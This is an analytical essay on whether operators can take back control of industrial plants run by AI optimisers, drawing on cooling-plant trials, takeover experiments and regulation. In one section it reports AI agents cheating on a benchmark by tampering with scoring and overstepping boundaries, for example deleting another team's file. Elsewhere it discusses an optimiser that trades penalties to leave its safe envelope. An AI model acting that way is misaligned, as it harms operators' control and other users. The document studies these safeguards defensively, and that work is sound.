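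The time needed also depends on the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, had 57 people take over a simulated automated car nine times each, with 7 seconds before a collision. In heavier traffic, the drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to crashing. Liang and colleagues propose adding a buffer to each driver's predicted takeover time, and found that a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds worked best. An envelope could similarly adapt to the crew on duty. If an experienced day crew needs at most 25 minutes and a smaller night crew 35, the tank's limit could be 87.5 by day and 82.5 at night. The AI would have to lower the level before the night shift began.

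*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to control-room work, in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with failures in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed and participants had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. Those with an AI adviser recovered the pressure faster than those who had only on-screen procedures and prioritised alarms. In the hardest scenario, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms, and the adviser made no clear difference to the outcome.

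An envelope based on the simpler failures would therefore be too generous for the hardest one. The envelope should also count only the help that remains after the AI stops. If the optimiser and the adviser run on the same computer, operators may lose both at once. Amazu and colleagues also used behaviour, such as response times and the number of displays opened, to try to predict whether a participant would succeed. A plant could use such predictions to revise its estimate of the time needed, but it would first have to test them on experienced crews.

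If people may need more time than is available to take over a plant, something else has to keep it safe until they do. *Physical AI* recommends a safe waiting behaviour for robots in this situation. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) requires a robot to stay in a safe state and alert the operator if a transfer of control fails. Automatic retreat does the same for a plant, and even a partial version enlarges the envelope. If a fixed-rule controller slows the rise in the tank's level to 0.1 points a minute, a crew that needs 35 minutes can still recover from 96.5.

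A filter could also stay in place after people take over. *Safety with Agency* (2025) presents one for racing drivers that changes their actions as little as possible and needs no explicit model of what they intend. In a plant, a similar filter might stop a hurried operator from opening the wrong valve, but it could also block an unusual but correct action, such as isolating part of a grid.

### Putting recoverability in the AI's objective

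Instead of blocking commands, designers can reward the AI for staying recoverable. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making other states harder to reach. They measure how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y* by

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over *π* of E[*γ*^*N*]

Here *π* is the agent's strategy, *N* is the number of steps it takes to reach *y*, E is the average over chance events, and *γ* is slightly below 1. *R* is close to 1 if the agent can reach *y* quickly, and 0 if it never can. The penalty compares the agent's new state with the state that would have resulted from doing nothing in that step. It averages the losses in *R* over all possible states *y*, without letting gains offset them.

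Because *R* is a maximum over the agent's strategies, it measures what the agent could reach with its best one. Suppose the AI can lower the tank by 5 points a minute, and *γ* is 0.99 per minute. It could return to the base state of 60 in 4 minutes from a level of 80, so *R* is 0.96 there. From 95 it would need 7 minutes, so *R* is 0.93. By this measure, filling the tank to 95 does almost no harm. Operators who need 20 minutes to stop the rise could get from 80 to 60 in 80 minutes, for a score of 0.45. From 95, the tank would overflow before they acted, so their score is 0.

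A penalty meant to protect takeovers would therefore have to use the procedures in *P* instead of the agent's best strategy. Even then, the AI could earn more reward by leaving the envelope and taking the penalty. If filling the tank to 95 earns 10 units of reward, and the penalty is 20 times the loss of 0.45, the AI gains 10 and loses 9, so it leaves the envelope. A larger penalty would prevent this at today's prices, but perhaps not when prices double.

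Designers can instead build the envelope into the AI as a hard limit, so that it never considers states outside the envelope, even those with higher rewards. The AI can then plan for the cheapest recoverable state instead of repeatedly choosing actions that a filter rejects. But the limit then works only as well as the AI does. A bug, an inaccurate model or a learned shortcut can take the plant out of the envelope with nothing to stop it.

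### Limits outside the AI

AI agents differ widely in how often they break the rules of a task. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The test has 25 scenarios, and cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one example, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

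Even a 0.8 per cent chance of breaking a rule each day, independently of other days, would give an agent a 55 per cent chance of at least one violation in 100 days. These rates are for general-purpose agents doing tasks on computers, so they don't predict how often a plant optimiser would leave its envelope. A narrow program that only chooses setpoints has fewer ways to break a rule. But the rates show why an owner shouldn't rely on an agent's good behaviour alone, particularly now that companies such as Honeywell are testing agents in control rooms.

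A filter outside the AI works the same way whatever the AI is trying to achieve. If the tank's limit is 82 and the AI sends a command for 95, the filter blocks it, whether the cause is a bug, a badly chosen reward or an attacker. The engineers who build the filter need to understand what the AI's commands would do to the plant, but they don't have to understand its goals or predict its decisions.

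This holds only if every command passes through the filter and the AI can't change the filter's settings or software. The filter also needs its own measurements. If it relied on an AI estimate of the tank's level that was 3 points too low, it would let the level reach 85, which leaves operators 30 minutes when the slowest crews need more than 35.

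## Whether such limits hold in practice: cost, drift and testing

A filter can hold a tank at 82, but people choose that number and can raise it when a fuller tank would earn more. The best-documented examples of owners setting such limits for an AI come from cooling plants. Google let an AI run the cooling in several of its data centres, and its AI lab DeepMind later tested a similar system on a university campus and in a commercial complex.

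### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to save energy on cooling. The operators learned from it, for example, that spreading the load across more machines could be better than using fewer. But carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort, and the operators asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced an AI that controls the cooling directly while the operators supervise it.

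Every five minutes, the AI collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would change the temperature and energy use. The AI then picks the combination that should use the least energy within its safety constraints. It runs in the cloud, so it sends its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checks the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

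The system has eight safety mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Rule out actions in which the AI has little confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against the operators' constraints in the cloud, then against local ones on site |
| Continuous monitoring | Detects when the AI breaks a constraint |
| Constant communication | Keeps the AI and the site in contact |
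| Automatic failover | Moves the system to a neutral state if the AI breaks a constraint |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the cooling when the AI doesn't |
| Human override | Takes priority over anything the AI does |

When an operator leaves AI mode, the site's conventional automation takes over the cooling, so the operator doesn't have to run it by hand. Google therefore addressed the takeover problem mainly by removing the need for people to step in quickly. This directly answers premise 5, as long as the conventional rules can handle whatever state the AI leaves the system in.

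When the AI first took direct control, it improved the cooling's energy efficiency by 12 per cent. Nine months later the improvement was about 30 per cent. Gamble and Gao measured both figures against the sites' performance before AI control, so other changes over the period may account for part of the gain.

Both sides of the debate can cite this system. Google confined the AI to a "narrower operating regime" and accepted smaller savings in return for safety and reliability. The system still saved a great deal, as the argument's opponents predict. But Gamble and Gao wrote that Google would expand the boundaries to save more as the technology matured.

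A more mature AI may justify running infrastructure closer to a limit while the AI is working, but it doesn't help operators or conventional rules recover any faster when they have to take over near that limit. An owner who wants to widen a recoverable range therefore needs evidence about how the fallback performs.

The AI also surprised the operators by learning to produce colder water than usual in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. That supports premise 2, but colder water probably gives operators more time, and spreading the load across more machines tends to leave more capacity in reserve. In both examples, the AI found unfamiliar ways to run the plant without obviously moving it towards a dangerous limit.

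Gamble and Gao gave no figures for how often AI control ended or how far temperatures moved afterwards. The savings therefore show that a confined AI can be worth having, but not how well the fallback works.

### Trials in two commercial settings

DeepMind and Google then worked with the building-controls company Trane to test a similar algorithm outside Google's buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran each cooling plant on alternate days for three months. Under the AI, the plant used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

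These savings are smaller than Google's but come from a better comparison, because both controllers operated in similar weather and with similar demand. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trials, so the AI would probably have saved more at a typical plant.

The AI had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the plant's measurements. It can always obey a constraint on its actions, such as a maximum setpoint for a chiller. A limit on a measured water temperature is harder to obey, because the temperature also depends on the weather and on how much cooling people use. The AI had to predict which actions would break such a limit and discard them. Luo and colleagues allowed small violations, and the AI stayed within these limits about as reliably as the rule-based controls did.

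DeepMind, Trane and the building managers wrote the constraints together. The managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of the constraints conflicted, which at times left the AI with no permitted action. Others were too strict, and the team relaxed them after noticing that the rule-based controller did things the AI was not allowed to do.

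Relaxing those limits was reasonable, since the plant had already run safely in the states the AI was barred from. But a constraint that is too strict is the easiest kind of mistake to find, because the AI gets stuck or visibly underperforms. If the managers had forgotten a constraint, the AI would have run the plant in a state they should have ruled out, and no alarm would have sounded. The constraints that Luo and colleagues describe protect comfort and equipment, and none of them depends on how long people would need to take over.

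One result shows how a sensible choice by an AI could mislead someone who takes over. The water in the shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C), but the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe. The AI learned to give the chiller a setpoint of 47 °F, which put the water in the pipe at exactly 45 °F. An operator might well think that setpoint was an error and lower it, which would waste some energy but do no harm. It would be worse if the AI stopped, the chiller held its last setpoint and a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, because the water would warm to 47 °F, over the limit.

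Luo and colleagues also used written rules, not the learned model, to decide how many chillers to run. They did this because the plant was not supposed to switch a chiller on or off more than once every two hours, and the model covered only the next 15 minutes. The rules were based on expert knowledge and past data. With written rules for that choice, the operators in the cooling-plant example would have known why two chillers were off, instead of losing time working it out.

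The AI did experiment with its other settings. In about 5 per cent of its decisions, it chose a promising action with an uncertain outcome in order to learn from the result. It made a decision every five minutes, so it ran about 14 experiments a day. These had to satisfy the same constraints, but an AI that learns this way will sometimes crash while the plant is in a state that is new even to the AI.

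Because the trial alternated days, control passed from the AI to the rules about 45 times in three months. This kept the fallback in regular use, so any faults in it would have shown up quickly. But the switches were planned and handed control to conventional automation, so they don't show how people would cope. To keep one controller's effects from distorting the other's results, Luo and colleagues also excluded the two hours after each switch, so their analysis omits the period that would be most relevant to a study of takeover.

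### The cost of staying recoverable

An owner who loosens a limit gains a little every day and rarely suffers a loss from it. In the tank example, a limit of 82.5 leaves enough time for 19 crews in 20, while a limit of 90 leaves enough for only the faster half. Suppose each extra point of storage earns $100 a day. Raising the limit from 82.5 to 90 then earns an extra $750 a day, or about $274,000 a year.

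The change also raises the expected number of overflows from one in ten years to one a year. If an overflow costs $2 million, that adds an average of $1.8 million a year in costs, so the owner loses about $1.5 million a year overall. But if the AI stops at random times, about 37 per cent of managers who made this bad decision would have no overflow in the first year. They could report higher profits and no accidents, and some would probably then propose a limit of 95.

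By this calculation, the wider limit is better if an overflow costs less than about $300,000, which may well be true for a tank of water. Owners of dangerous plants should not expect their own experience to correct a bad limit in time, because an accident may be the first clear evidence that the limit is wrong.

Keeping a plant recoverable may sacrifice less of the AI's savings when it matters most. In the commercial trials, the AI's percentage savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load. Luo and colleagues suggest that this was because the machines were running near full capacity, which left the AI fewer choices. Those are also the hours when operators of a cooling plant have the least time to respond. An owner who returned the plant to a familiar configuration on the hottest afternoons would keep it recoverable during the most dangerous hours and might lose only a modest part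 of the year's savings.

### Limits that go out of date

A limit can also become unsafe without being changed. The tank's limit of 82.5 assumes that operators need 35 minutes to take control. If they lose practice and need 50, the highest level from which they can recover falls to 75. The AI hasn't changed and the filter still works, but the limit it enforces is now too high. If the operators begin a takeover at 82.5, the tank overflows after 35 minutes, 15 minutes before they have control.

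The plant also changes. Luo and colleagues report that chillers lose capacity over months and years as scale, dirt and corrosion build up, and that sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. If wear makes the tank fill slightly faster after the AI stops, the limit falls further.

| Time needed | Rise per minute | Highest recoverable level |
|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 0.5 points | 82.5 |
| 50 minutes | 0.5 points | 75 |
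| 35 minutes | 0.6 points | 79 |
| 50 minutes | 0.6 points | 70 |

The experiments on skill loss don't show whether a real crew's takeover time would rise from 35 minutes to 50, or how quickly. An owner can allow for this by giving the limit an expiry date. If no crew has shown within the past six months that it can take over in 35 minutes, the filter could drop the limit to 75 until one does. The company would then have a financial reason to hold the drill.

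Some official advice could make drift harder to notice. CISA and its partner agencies write in their guidance on AI in industrial control that safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection as operators' processes mature. Anomaly detection can catch subtle faults that a fixed threshold would miss, but it can also miss slow drift. Suppose a detector compares the tank's level with that of recent weeks, and the AI raises the average by 0.1 points a day. Each day looks much like the one before, but after 75 days the average has risen from 82.5 to 90. It is therefore safer to add such a detector to a fixed limit than to replace the limit with it.

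### Effects that single-site limits miss

A crew may be unable to recover several sites at once even if each site is within its own limit. Suppose the same AI runs three tanks, each with a limit of 82.5, and one crew looks after all of them. If a faulty update stops the AI everywhere and the crew needs 35 minutes to take control of each tank, it will control the first after 35 minutes, the second after 70 and the third after 105. The limits would have to be 82.5, 65 and 47.5, but safety reviewers who assessed each tank separately would have approved 82.5 for all three.

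A site that falls back to safe settings can also disturb other sites. If 12 data centres lose the same optimiser on a hot afternoon, each may start its idle chillers and draw an extra megawatt. A local grid with 10 megawatts to spare can't supply them all. Each site's plan assumes that the power will stay on, which would be true if just one site needed the extra megawatt.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, make the general point that infrastructures depend on one another, and that electricity and communications often spread a failure to the rest. They argue that AI copes well with variation that resembles its training data but can behave unpredictably in a new kind of crisis. People are not reliable then either, because stress and too much information narrow their attention. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore want infrastructure to combine four kinds of oversight,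 and to switch between them as conditions change:

- **Fully automated:** the AI acts without routine human involvement but within fixed safety limits, for example to balance a grid within milliseconds.
- **Human on the loop:** the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it or take back control. This suits steady operation.
- **Human in the loop:** the AI can't act until a person approves. This suits decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service.
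- **Human in command:** people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for escalation, and make the strategic choices in a crisis.

Takeover matters most when a human is on the loop, because that person is supposed to take back control from an AI that has been acting by itself.

Sharma and Pursiainen draw on international standards to argue that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. They also call for investment in exercises and simulator training. Their paper is a proposal based on earlier literature. It doesn't test the four kinds of oversight or define how much time is enough for people to take over, so each owner would have to measure that.

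### Testing whether people can take over

The most direct test is to switch the AI off without warning the crew and time how long they take to steady the plant. The drill should remove everything a real failure would, including alarm sorting and work instructions if the AI provides them.

The owner could run such a drill without endangering the plant by starting with the tank at 70 instead of 82.5. If the crew needs 40 minutes, the level peaks at 90 and the tank doesn't overflow. Starting from 82.5, the same response would have taken the level to 102.5, so the owner learns that the limit is too high. A drill from a lower level may still overstate the crew's ability, because the AI may use stranger valve positions when the tank is fuller. Crews could practise handling those states on a simulator.

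Proving that takeovers are reliable takes many drills. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of takeovers would succeed, an owner needs 59 successful drills in a row. At one a month, that takes almost five years, and by then the crews, the plant and the AI will all have changed. Sites with similar equipment could pool their results, and simulators could supply more. A few drills can still expose a bad limit, since two failures in five would discredit a claim of 95 per cent reliability.

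Drills are cheaper than they might seem. If a plant ran without its AI for one day in every 14, it would lose about 7 per cent of the savings, so a saving of 13 per cent would fall to about 12. The owner would also have to pay for extra staff and accept a small risk of mishaps on those days.

One proposal for petrochemical plants would have each plant show that it can operate for 72 hours without AI. The plant would define in advance what triggers switching off the AI, such as corrupted sensor data, unstable control or an operator's suspicion that something is wrong. Console operators could then act on those triggers without waiting for permission from AI specialists. The plant would also set a target for the time to safe manual control, for example 30 minutes, and record how many staff had taken part in a drill. After a switch-off, the AI would at first return only as an adviser while people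 kept running the unit.

The proposal includes a hypothetical exercise covering the first 24 hours after a high-pressure distillation column loses its AI. The participants expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but find that it could take much longer. A junior operator has only seen running the column without the optimiser covered in training slides. Because the exercise is hypothetical, it offers no evidence about how long a takeover lasts, but it is useful as a list of things to check in a real drill.

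A 72-hour run without AI covers six 12-hour shifts, so it shows whether the company has enough trained people, whether the base state is sustainable and whether fatigue causes mistakes. If the run begins with a planned handover, it doesn't test the first few minutes after a sudden failure, as a surprise drill does. The cooling plant's crew could pass a 72-hour test that began at 22 °C on four chillers and still lose the servers 8 minutes after a crash at 28 °C. A convincing test would begin with an unannounced switch-off from a state the AI had chosen, then continue for 72 hours.

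### What authorities ask for

American and allied security agencies, an enforcer of US grid standards, the European Union and New York State have all addressed AI in infrastructure. In the measures described here, they mostly ask for oversight, a fallback or paperwork, and none of them requires owners to show that people can take over from an AI in time.

Guidance that CISA and eight other agencies published on December 3rd 2025 recommends that plant owners have a way back to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends that their safety and incident plans cover the AI's possible failures and how to bypass or replace it. Operators should learn to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. Contracts should let the operator disable AI features, and owners should ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to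 its vendor. The agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

All of this would make a takeover easier. But the guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum time for a takeover and no schedule of drills with the AI switched off. An owner could follow it closely and still not know whether the night crew needs 10 minutes or 50 to take over.

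The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, and a regional body, Texas RE, enforces them in most of Texas. In a March 2026 talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, Dziho (2026) said that Texas RE rates AI as a moderate risk. Dziho recommended that people review an AI's advice and that companies fit AI into NERC's existing standards. The recommendations assumed that AI advises and that an operator reviews each prediction before anyone makes a decision.

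Dziho showed why the review matters with a small demonstration model, which missed 5 of the 21 points with abnormal voltage on a test network. The skills an operator needs to catch such misses would also help in a takeover. However, the talk was educational, created no new duties and proposed no test of how operators manage when the model is unavailable.

The EU's AI Act is binding and, as Sharma and Pursiainen summarise it, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act doesn't ban fully automated operation, but companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where relevant, the systems need built-in limits that they can't override, and the people overseeing them need the competence, training and authority to do so.

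These duties are not yet in force. An amending regulation delayed the deadline for this group of high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2nd 2027, but left the duty of human oversight unchanged (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The amendments simplify compliance but keep the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

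Competence and training could include practice at takeover, and a strict regulator might read the law that way. But a person can have the authority to stop an AI, and know how to do it, without being able to run the plant afterwards. It is also unclear how many optimisers count as safety components. An owner could argue that a program installed to save energy has no safety function. That argument looks weak if the program moves the plant so close to a limit that its failure would endanger people, but a court or regulator may have to settle it. The list of services doesn't include chemical plants like the one at Yokkaichi.

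New York's order of September 17th 2026 is also binding, but it mainly collects information. Besides an inventory of their AI, utilities must disclose their policies and procedures for it. The state's Public Service Commission will judge these against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI, Utility Dive reports. The commission's worries include "functional brittleness", which is close to the concern about abrupt failure. The utilities' answers, which were due in mid-November, will show regulators where AI is in use and what the written procedures are, but a procedure for switching to manual control can look complete even if nobody has tried it.

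The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already expects plants to demonstrate regularly that crews can act in time after a fire. New York could apply the same idea by adding three questions to its inventory. For each AI system that controls equipment, a utility would report when it last switched the system off without warning, how long the crew took to steady the plant, and how long the plant would have stayed within its limits if nobody had acted.
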